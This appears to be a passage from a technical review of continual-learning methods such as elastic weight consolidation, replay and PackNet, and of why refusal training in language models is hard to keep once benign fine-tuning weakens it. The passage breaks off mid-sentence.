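# Task boundaries in continual learning and the retention of safety behavior

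## Continual learning, tasks and safety training

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a model can keep learning from changing data without losing what it learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data, meaning one whose distribution changes over time. People do this fairly well. A pianist can take up the violin and still play the piano. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, do it badly because of how they are trained.

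A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In each training step, the network processes a small batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way. The loss is computed only on the current batch, so if the batches now contain only Spanish sentences, a step that improves the network's Spanish lowers the loss even if it ruins the network's French.

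McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and the networks lost most of the first set after only a little training on the second. People forget far less than this, so McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic, and researchers still speak of catastrophic forgetting. The forgetting was worse than Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986. They thought the many small updates for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but the updates do not. The same network can learn both sets if the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of room in the network. Many companies therefore retrain their models from scratch on old and new data together, which is expensive.

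A network could avoid forgetting by never changing, but then it would learn nothing. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge stability and the ability to acquire new knowledge plasticity, and a method that improves one often costs some of the other. Average accuracy hides the trade. A network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% and 0%. So researchers also report backward transfer, which Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, writes as

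$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\left(A_{m,j} - A_{j,j}\right),$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $m$ is the number of tasks. A value of −0.3 means that accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 30 points on average. The term $A_{j,j}$ is the accuracy at the moment when task $j$ ended, so even the usual measure of forgetting presupposes that somebody knows when that was.

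### Five tasks, three scenarios

From here on, a *task* means a stretch of training data with one distribution and one objective, such as a set of coding problems. A *task boundary*, or task switch, is the point in training when the data change from one task to another. *Task identity* is a label for the task an example belongs to. A learner may receive this label during training, at test time, both or neither.

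The standard toy problem is Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and the split version divides the ten digits into five tasks. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* gives the usual layout, with {0, 1} as the first task, {2, 3} as the second, and so on. The network trains on one pair at a time, and after the last pair it is tested on images of all ten digits.

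How hard this is depends on what comes with the test image. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three scenarios:

- In *task-incremental* learning the network receives the image together with its task identity. If the label says "second task", the network only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- In *domain-incremental* learning it receives the image alone, but the question is the same in every task: is this the first or the second digit of its pair? (In the layout above, that amounts to even or odd.) The network can answer without working out the task.
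- In *class-incremental* learning it receives the image alone and must name the digit, out of all ten.

Adel illustrates the difficulty of the class-incremental scenario with a network that first learns to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2, and later a 7 from an 8. In this scenario, unlike the task-incremental one, the network must then also tell a 1 from a 7, although it never trained on the two together.

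The 2022 experiments used the same basic network for all three scenarios and ran each scenario 20 times. Every run had sharp task boundaries and supplied task identity during training, so the scenarios differ in what happens at test time.

| Scenario | Given at test time | Accuracy, trained task after task | Accuracy, trained on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Image and task identity | 84.3% | 99.7% |
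| Domain-incremental | Image | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Image | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in the domain-incremental scenario, so 60.1% is poor. The 19.9% is no better than the roughly 20% a network would get if it had retained only the last two digits and always answered with one of them.

Which methods seem to prevent forgetting also depends on whether the model is given the task label at test time. Elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights near their old values, scored 99.1% in the task-incremental scenario, 63.0% in the domain-incremental one and 20.6% in the class-incremental one. Training a separate small network for each task, and using the label to pick the right one at test time, scored 99.6% and rules out forgetting by construction. A high task-incremental score may therefore depend heavily on the label.

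### Streams without boundaries

Data outside the laboratory seldom arrive in five neat blocks. In a *task-free* stream the learner receives neither boundaries nor task identities, and the mixture of tasks may shift gradually. At training step $n$ each example comes from

$$\sum_t \pi_t(n)\,\mathcal{D}_t,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data distribution of task $t$ and $\pi_t(n)$ is the probability of drawing from it at that step. In a task-free Split MNIST, the share of zeros and ones might slide from 100% to 60% to 10% while twos and threes take their place. Zeros could also return later.

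In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) distinguish this kind of slow mixing from a case in which the data themselves change, as when pictures of cheetahs gradually turn into pictures of cats. In both cases, no single step marks the end of the old task. This is a practical problem because the methods of the time needed a signal at each switch to carry out some core operation, such as changing the terms of the loss.

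Sometimes, though, the task can be inferred from the data. In class-incremental Split MNIST, a batch that contains only the labels 2 and 3 must come from the task with those digits. Zeno and colleagues used this by training only the output units whose labels occur in the current batch, and accuracy rose from about 20% to about 50% without the network receiving any new information.

Some continual learning terms are ambiguous or easily confused. "Task-agnostic" can mean that the learner isn't told the task at test time, that it isn't told the task during training, that it isn't told when tasks switch, or that there are no discrete tasks. It is clearer to call the setting *task-free* and to call a method *boundary-agnostic* if it performs the same training steps whether or not a boundary has passed. A task-based stream delivers its training data in blocks, while task-incremental learning supplies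 the task label at test time. Both task-based and task-free streams can occur in any of the three scenarios.

### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its first training on a huge body of text gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to decline harmful requests consistently. It learns this in later stages, together called post-training.

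The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a request $x$ and a model answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives more probability to each token of the example. The training set mixes ordinary requests and helpful answers with harmful requests and refusals. Not many refusals are necessary. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a share of about 5% often suffices for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

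The next stage trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. *RISA* (2026) traces this line of work from InstructGPT, which combined RLHF with supervised examples, to direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes some recent safety training that uses reinforcement learning to make a model reason about the intent behind a request before it answers.

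In Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, refusals were strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and the developers' own later training weakened them somewhat. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful prompts. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts. For the Instruct version, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 9.8% after reinforcement learning. The small rise on SORRY-Bench could be noise, since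 the test drew one answer per prompt, but the rise on AILuminate is harder to dismiss.

Training often continues after release, when a company or customer fine-tunes the finished model for a particular job. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper option is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes

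$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ may be as low as 1 or 2. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while at rank 4 the two thin matrices have 98,304 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For GPT-3, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting one such *adapter* and adding another switches the model between tasks, but someone has to know which task is at hand.

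Even when $W_0$ is frozen, a small adapter can change what the model refuses, because the model's output depends on the sum of $W_0$ and the adapter's update.

### Measuring refusal

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of such requests as

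$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right],$$

where the judge is another language model. Despite the name there need not be an attacker, and many studies simply ask the harmful question.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how answers are judged. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used two models to sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and counted compliance. Comparing ASR levels across such set-ups makes little sense, but a change within one set-up is informative. A model can also show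 a low ASR because training has damaged it so badly that its answers are incoherent.

A model that refuses everything can appear safe, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to safety training, in which the model learns to refuse in response to cues from the harmful examples, including some harmless words. A common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of the 250 safe prompts that the model refuses, as judged by a classifier called WildGuard. It counts classifier outputs without a readable verdict as non-refusals, so the rate may be slightly low.

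### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's fine-tuning service) and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data. The main dataset was Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The team tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. A single pass through Alpaca raised the share of answers with the top harmfulness score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another harmless instruction set, raised it somewhat less (from 4.5% to 23.9%, and from 0.6% to 12.1%). The team followed the official recipe for Llama-2, so careless settings don't explain that model's increase, although larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models more harmful.

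The effect also occurs in newer models. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 models. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten points in 84 of them, mostly after training on general instruction data and rarely after training on math or medical questions.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations: catastrophic forgetting of the safety training, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Cao and colleagues tested one version of the forgetting account. On each original model, they fitted a linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by the network's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. Just before the answer begins, however, the internal states for harmful requests had moved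 closer to those for harmless ones, and the shift was larger in models whose refusal had weakened more. The experiment does not establish that this shift causes the compliance, but it suggests that the models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and have become less likely to refuse them, so a method that preserves only the ability to tell the two apart would not preserve refusal.

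Continual learning seems a natural place to look for a remedy, because the field has spent decades studying how models can retain old learning while acquiring new. Here, refusal is the earlier learning and Alpaca is the new data. Much of that work was developed on problems like Split MNIST, where a model trains on zeros and ones, then moves on to the next pair of digits. But a harmful request can come in the middle of a coding job, a math lesson or an idle chat, and the model should refuse it in all of them. This raises the question of how methods built around task boundaries perform when the behavior to be retained is needed in every task.

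## What continual-learning methods do at a task switch

Suppose a model finishes training on coding problems and the next batch contains math. Plain gradient descent just takes its next step, but most continual-learning methods do something extra. Some store a *snapshot*, which may be a copy of the model's parameters, a copy of its outputs, or a score for how much each parameter matters. Some re-divide a *replay buffer*, a store of earlier examples that the program mixes into later training. Others set aside new parameters for the math.

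These methods act at the task boundary, which also determines which data a snapshot describes. If the program takes the snapshot right when training switches from coding to math, it can measure which weights matter for coding, because it still has coding examples and weights that work well on them. A thousand steps later, the available examples are math problems and the weights have already changed. The method runs without an error in both cases, but the late snapshot may protect weights that coding never needed.

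### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), is the clearest example of the boundary's role. A large network has many parameter settings that solve a task about equally well, so a good setting for a new task B probably exists close to the one that training found for task A. EWC keeps the search nearby by pulling each parameter toward its value at the end of task A, as if by a spring that is stiffer for parameters that matter more to task A.

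The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable parameters $\theta$ given the data $\mathcal{D}$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(\mathcal{D}),$$

where $-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the usual loss. Now split the data into two parts, $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$, and assume that they are independent once $\theta$ is fixed. The rule becomes

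$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \mathcal{D}_A).$$

The term $\log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta)$ is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, so the program can compute it from the current data. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so training can ignore it. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as $\log p(\mathcal{D}_B)$, which Huszár (2017) corrects in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* because the two datasets are independent only given $\theta$.) All the information about task A is in the middle term, $\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$.

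So far the split could fall anywhere. Bayes' rule holds just as well if $\mathcal{D}_A$ is half the coding problems, or a single batch. The boundary starts to matter when EWC approximates the middle term, which is far too complicated to compute for a neural network. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centered on $\theta_A^*$, the parameters at the end of task A. If training has reached a minimum there, the slope is zero and only the curvature is left:

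$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) \approx \frac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_A^*) + \text{constant}.$$

For a network with a million parameters, the curvature matrix $H$ has a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal and estimates them with the *Fisher information*, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta = \theta_A^*}\right)^2\right].$$

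In words, take an input from task A, draw an output from the trained network, and measure how much a small change in parameter $i$ would alter the log-probability of that output. Then square the result and average over many inputs. During task B, training minimizes the loss on that task plus the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

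Obtaining both stored quantities requires knowing when task A ended. The anchor $\theta_A^*$ should be a minimum for task A, because an expansion around any point with a nonzero slope would include a linear term that EWC leaves out. The Fisher information is an average over task A's inputs, so the program must compute this average while it still has those inputs and can tell them apart from the rest. In their Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed the Fisher information at each task switch.

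A case with two parameters shows what the penalty does. Let both have their anchor at 0, with $F = (100, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, and let the new task have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$ for each parameter. Without a penalty, both would move to 1. With it, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}F_i\,\theta_i^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{1 + F_i}.$$

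The important parameter stops at about 0.01 and the other at 0.5. If the Fisher values are right, the loss on the old task rises by about 0.13, instead of by 50.5 without the penalty. The loss on the new task falls from 1 to about 0.62. A penalty with stiffness 100 on both parameters would protect the old task better, but the loss on the new task would fall only to 0.98.

The importance values have to come from the right data, though. If the program measured importance on the wrong examples and got $F = (1, 100)$, the parameter that matters would move to 0.5, and the old loss would rise by about 12.5.

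Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on several versions of MNIST, one after another, each with the pixels of all images shuffled in its own fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next version properly. With EWC, the network could learn the next version and still retain the earlier ones.

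In the harder Atari experiments, an agent played ten games in random order, returned to some of them several times, and used a task-recognition module to infer which game it was playing. The researchers capped the score on each game at 1, roughly human level. Without EWC, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. EWC added a penalty for a game only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it, presumably because there is little point in protecting a game the agent hasn't learned.

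In a further test, the researchers added noise to the weights only in directions that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect on the output. The score dropped anyway, which suggests that EWC fell short because it leaves the network free to change some weights that the old task still needs.

### Computing the Fisher information

The original EWC paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher information, and implementations compute it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of these ways on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks. The network received the task label at test time, and each figure is an average over 30 runs.

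| Version | Gradient that the program squares | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | For every possible label, weighted by its probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, for 500 random old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled | For one label drawn from the network's own probabilities | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | For the correct label only | 83.3% | 817 s |
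| Batched | The sum over 128 examples, correct labels only | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | None | 69.5% | 627 s |

Any version is much better than none. The exact versions score about 1.5 points higher, which is not a large lead given standard errors of around 0.7 points on each figure. On the easier Split MNIST, all five scored about 99%.

The versions differ much more in the best value of $\lambda$, which was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one on Split MNIST. A network with two possible labels shows how such gaps can arise. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the exact Fisher information with respect to its raw output score is $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001. The empirical version uses only the correct label and gives $0.001^2$, a thousand times less. The better the network has learned the old task, the less the empirical version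 penalizes changes to its weights, unless $\lambda$ makes up for it.

In the batched version, gradients from different examples can cancel before they are squared. If one example has a gradient of +3 and another −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of their sum is 0. According to van de Ven, this is probably the most common version, since popular software libraries use it and PyTorch, the usual framework, normally returns only the combined gradient for a batch. Because the versions can produce different values, a $\lambda$ copied from one EWC paper may be useless in another. The exact version also requires a lot of computation for language models, because the "labels" are the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next. Using fewer examples, which van de Ven recommends when computing power is short, does not reduce the computation needed for each example.

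### Online EWC

With a third task C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed to keep the network close to both $\theta_A^*$ and $\theta_B^*$. Huszár showed that this counts the data from task A twice. The spring to $\theta_A^*$ was already pulling while the network learned task B, so $\theta_B^*$ is a compromise between the two tasks. Applying the Gaussian approximation consistently gives one spring per parameter, anchored at the latest value $\theta_{B,i}^*$. Apart from a small term for the prior, its stiffness is

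$$s_i = \lambda_A F_{A,i} + \lambda_B F_{B,i}.$$ Separate penalties favor the tasks that the network learned first, although researchers may never notice this if they tune each $\lambda$ for the best result. The single penalty also saves memory. After ten tasks, the original scheme stores ten anchors and ten sets of Fisher values. The single penalty requires one anchor and one running sum.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, developed this into *online EWC*. After task $k$, the program updates the stored values by

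$$F_k^* = \gamma F_{k-1}^* + F_k,$$

with $\gamma$ below 1, and moves the anchor to the current parameters. The researchers also normalize the Fisher values of each task. Otherwise tasks on which the network is very sure of its outputs would get stronger protection for no good reason.

Despite its name, online EWC still needs to know when the task switches. At each switch, the program moves the anchor, computes $F_k$ from the data of the task that has just ended, and adds it to the total. It no longer needs the task identity, because it takes the same steps whichever task has ended. Schwarz and colleagues argue that a switch is much easier to detect than an identity, because a change in simple statistics of the data is often enough. Their full system also uses the boundary to move between two phases of learning. One part of the network learns the new task, and when that task ends, a second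 part learns to reproduce the first part's outputs while online EWC protects what the second part has already learned.

To save memory, the method drops the penalty that pulled the network back toward its parameters from the first task, so the network remembers older tasks less well, as Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge. The factor $\gamma$ increases this forgetting by design. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Fisher values from a given task have only 35% of their original weight after ten more switches. This frees capacity for new tasks but is poorly suited to refusal, which a model learns early and should keep permanently. Adel describes another online variant, from 2018, that keeps a moving average of one set of Fisher values for all tasks and is slightly less sensitive to its settings.

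### Measuring importance during training

EWC measures importance in a separate pass at the end of a task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, do it along the way. At every training step $n$, their method multiplies the gradient $g_i$ of each parameter by the change $\delta_i$ that the step makes to it. The running sum

$$\omega_i = -\sum_n g_i(n)\,\delta_i(n)$$

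estimates how much parameter $i$ has contributed to lowering the loss. When the task ends, the program adds

$$\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

to the parameter's total importance $\Omega_i$. Here $\Delta_i$ is the distance that the parameter moved during the task, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A parameter that lowered the loss by 0.2 while moving 0.5 gets an importance of about 0.8. Another that moved 2 for the same gain gets 0.05. During the next task, the penalty is $c\,\Omega_i(\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2$, where $\tilde\theta_i$ is the parameter's value at the last switch and $c$ sets the overall strength.

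Synaptic Intelligence depends on task boundaries. It adds to the running sum $\omega_i$ at every training step without revisiting old data, but it updates $\Omega_i$ and $\tilde\theta_i$ only at the end of a task, when it also resets $\omega_i$ to zero. Since $\Omega_i$ starts at zero, the penalty stays at zero until the first task switch is signaled. If that never happens, the method is the same as ordinary training, apart from tracking $\omega_i$.

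A more practical problem is that the measurement has to run while the network learns the behavior. As De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues point out in *A continual learning survey* (2019), a network someone else has already trained has no record of which parameters lowered the loss. Someone who downloads a safety-trained model could compute Fisher values, given suitable examples, but could not reconstruct $\omega_i$.

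Recent work still makes these updates at the task switch. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses a variant of Synaptic Intelligence that computes new importance values and sets a new reference before training on the next task. The variant sets negative importance estimates to zero so that the latest task cannot weaken the protection of earlier ones. The paper combines it with other methods, including O-LoRA, which trains adapters task by task and resets the trainable part at every boundary.

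### Recording outputs and storing examples

A network can change many of its weights and still give the same answers, so some methods protect its outputs rather than its weights. They use *distillation*, which means training a model to match the outputs of another model or of an earlier version of itself.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, applied this to image classifiers. Before training on a new task, their method (LwF) runs the old network on the new task's images and records the probabilities that it gives to the old labels. It then adds output units for the new labels, trains those alone for a while, and finally trains the whole network. The loss has one term for the correct new labels and another,

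$$-\sum_l y'_l \log \hat{y}'_l,$$

that pulls the current outputs $\hat{y}'$ for the old labels toward the recorded ones $y'$. The primes mean that the method first takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the network also has to preserve how the old model ranked the unlikely labels.

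At a task switch, LwF records the old network's outputs on the new images and adds output units. It needs no old data, so it can be used when those data are private or lost. But it preserves the old network's behavior only on the new images, which works badly if they look nothing like the old ones. De Lange and colleagues tested LwF on a sequence of ten very different groups of species, and accuracy on earlier groups fell by 13.8 points on average. It did much better when the tasks were random selections from one pool of classes. This is a serious weakness for retaining refusal. If the new task is a set of ordinary coding problems, the old model's recorded answers contain no refusals, and a model that matches those answers may still lose the behavior.

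iCaRL adds stored examples. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, designed it for class-incremental learning with a fixed budget of $K$ images. When new classes arrive, the program runs the current network on the new images and on the stored ones, records its outputs for the old classes, and trains the network to reproduce them while it learns the new classes. Then it re-divides the buffer. With $t$ classes so far, each gets $K/t$ places, so a buffer of 2,000 images holds 200 per class for ten classes and 100 per class for twenty. iCaRL keeps the images of each class in order of priority, such that the first few always give a good approximation of the class average, and it can shorten a list by cutting off the end.

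iCaRL needs no separate signal that the task has switched, because it can detect the switch from labels it has not seen before. Refusal does not provide such a signal. A language model uses the same tokens to answer coding and math questions, so a new task need not bring new labels.

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) also stores examples, but it uses them to restrict each update. Before a step, it computes the gradient $g$ on the new data and a gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of every earlier task $k$. It accepts the step if

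$$g \cdot g_k \geq 0 \quad \text{for every earlier task } k,$$

which means that, to a first approximation, no old loss goes up. Otherwise it looks for the closest direction that satisfies all the conditions. Take $g = (1, -1)$ and a single old task with $g_1 = (0, 1)$. Their product is −1, so the step would harm the old task, and GEM uses $(1, 0)$ instead.

GEM needs each stored example to be labeled with its task, but it doesn't store a snapshot of the network at the switch. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, treat having these labels as equivalent to knowing the task boundaries, because a change of label marks a boundary and the labels can be recovered by counting boundaries. They note that counting only works if no task ever returns. A-GEM, a simplified version of GEM, doesn't need the labels because it compares the new gradient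 with one average over the whole buffer. As a result, a step may harm one old task as long as it helps the others enough.

### New parameters for each task

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to stop changing the parameters that old tasks use. Progressive Networks add a complete new network, or column, for each task and freeze the earlier ones. The new column can use features from the old columns through extra connections. Because the old columns are frozen, the model can't forget an old task, but it can't improve on one either. The model also becomes very large. Schwarz and colleagues say its size grows with the square of the number of tasks, which makes sense because every new column connects to all the earlier ones.

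PackNet fits several tasks into one network. For each task, it trains all the free weights, removes those closest to zero and retrains the rest. It then freezes the weights it kept and stores a mask recording which weights belong to the task. The removed weights are free for the next task. If every task keeps half of the free weights, the first gets 50% of the network, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, so few weights are left after several tasks.

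A missed boundary does more damage in PackNet than in EWC. PackNet would treat coding and math as one task, so training on math would overwrite the unprotected coding weights. But PackNet works very well when it has clear boundaries during training and the task label at test time, which it needs to choose a mask. De Lange and colleagues gave both to all 11 methods they compared, and PackNet had the highest average accuracy on all three benchmarks. On a sequence of eight very different problems, from flowers to house numbers, its best result was 64.9%, against 42.0% for EWC and 30.6% for LwF.

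### Three requirements

Outside experiments, a learner often has neither task labels nor clear task boundaries. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018), Farquhar and Gal proposed five core principles for a fair test, one of which is that the learner gets no task labels at test time. Their example was a Mars rover that crosses different kinds of terrain. If the rover could reliably tell rock from dust, it could learn a separate way of driving on each and might not need continual learning. They mentioned unclear task boundaries and limited memory only as further challenges.

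A year later, De Lange and colleagues listed ten properties that an ideal method should have. Buzzega and colleagues took three of them as their main requirements: a method should train without task boundaries, make predictions without a task label, and use a bounded amount of memory regardless of the number of tasks. The table shows how they judged 16 methods against these requirements, and what each method does at a task switch.

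| Method | Step at a task switch | No boundaries in training | No task label at test time | Constant memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Networks | Adds a column, freezes the others | No | No | No |
| PackNet | Removes, retrains and freezes weights | No | No | No |
| Hard Attention to the Task (HAT) | Stores a mask over the network's units | No | No | No |
| LwF | Records old outputs on new data | No | No | Yes |
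| iCaRL | Records outputs, re-divides the buffer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Function Distance Regularization (FDR) | Records outputs on stored examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hindsight Anchor Learning (HAL) | Constructs typical examples of the finished task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Synaptic Intelligence | Updates importance, moves the anchor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online EWC | Computes Fisher values, moves the anchor | No | Yes | Yes |
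| GEM | Starts a separate memory for the new task | No | Yes | Yes |
| A-GEM | None, with a suitable buffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience replay, Meta-Experience Replay (MER), Gradient-based Sample Selection (GSS) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dark Experience Replay, in two versions | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A-GEM gets its "yes" for boundaries only if its buffer is a random sample of all the examples seen so far, which was not the case in the original version. De Lange and colleagues calculate that GEM's storage grows with the number of tasks, because it keeps a gradient for each one. The original EWC would fail the memory requirement for a similar reason. The methods that meet all three requirements mix old examples into training or, like A-GEM and GSS, use the old examples' gradients. Dark Experience Replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced,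 also stores the network's earlier outputs.

A "yes" means that a method can run under the condition, not necessarily that the network will remember much. Buzzega and colleagues also tested most of these methods on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 and gave the task boundaries to every method that needed them. Online EWC scored 19.5%, no better than plain training at 19.6%. Simple experience replay, which did not use the boundaries, reached 44.8% with 200 stored images. iCaRL, which did use them, reached 49.0% with the same buffer size. With 5,120 stored images, however, iCaRL scored 55.1% and simple replay scored 82.5%. In this test, having old examples to train on mattered far more than knowing when the tasks changed.

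## Why safety behavior has no start, end or label of its own

EWC and similar methods protect a finished task, such as a fixed set of coding problems. Refusal is harder to define as a finished task, because a model should refuse harmful coding requests while it learns to code, harmful chemistry requests once it knows chemistry, and both while it trains on math.

### A loss on one distribution, a condition on every input

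For a task $t$ with data distribution $\mathcal{D}_t$, training looks for parameters with a low average loss,

$$L_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

Remembering the task means keeping $L_t$ low later on. Since $\mathcal{D}_t$ doesn't change, researchers can set aside a test set when the task ends and use it for years.

Safety is a condition on inputs, with no distribution of its own. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the inputs that the model may ever meet, $\theta_n$ the parameters at training step $n$, and $\epsilon$ a small failure rate that the developer will tolerate. The condition is

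$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_n}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[y \text{ is unsafe}\right] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and every } n.$$

The safety condition must hold for every input, and a high average score doesn't show that it does. If one coding request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that complies with every harmful request can still score 99.9% on coding.

The set $\mathcal{X}$ also includes requests for things the model can't do yet. A model that can't write working code does little damage by agreeing to write malware. Once it has learned to code, agreeing is dangerous, even if the coding data contained no harmful requests. So safety training can't be completed the way a coding course can. Class-incremental learning has a milder version of this problem because the images of a new class come with labels, while a model that learns to code may never see an example of code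 it should refuse to write.

Harmful requests can come at any time, mixed in with ordinary ones, and nothing in an input marks it as a safety case. A program can often guess the task from the data, because coding problems look like code and math problems look like math. But a harmful request in the middle of a coding job also looks like code, so this method doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the job.

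Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, write down a similar contrast. Standard continual learning, in their account, minimizes the new task's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old parameters. For safety they replace the penalty with a constraint,

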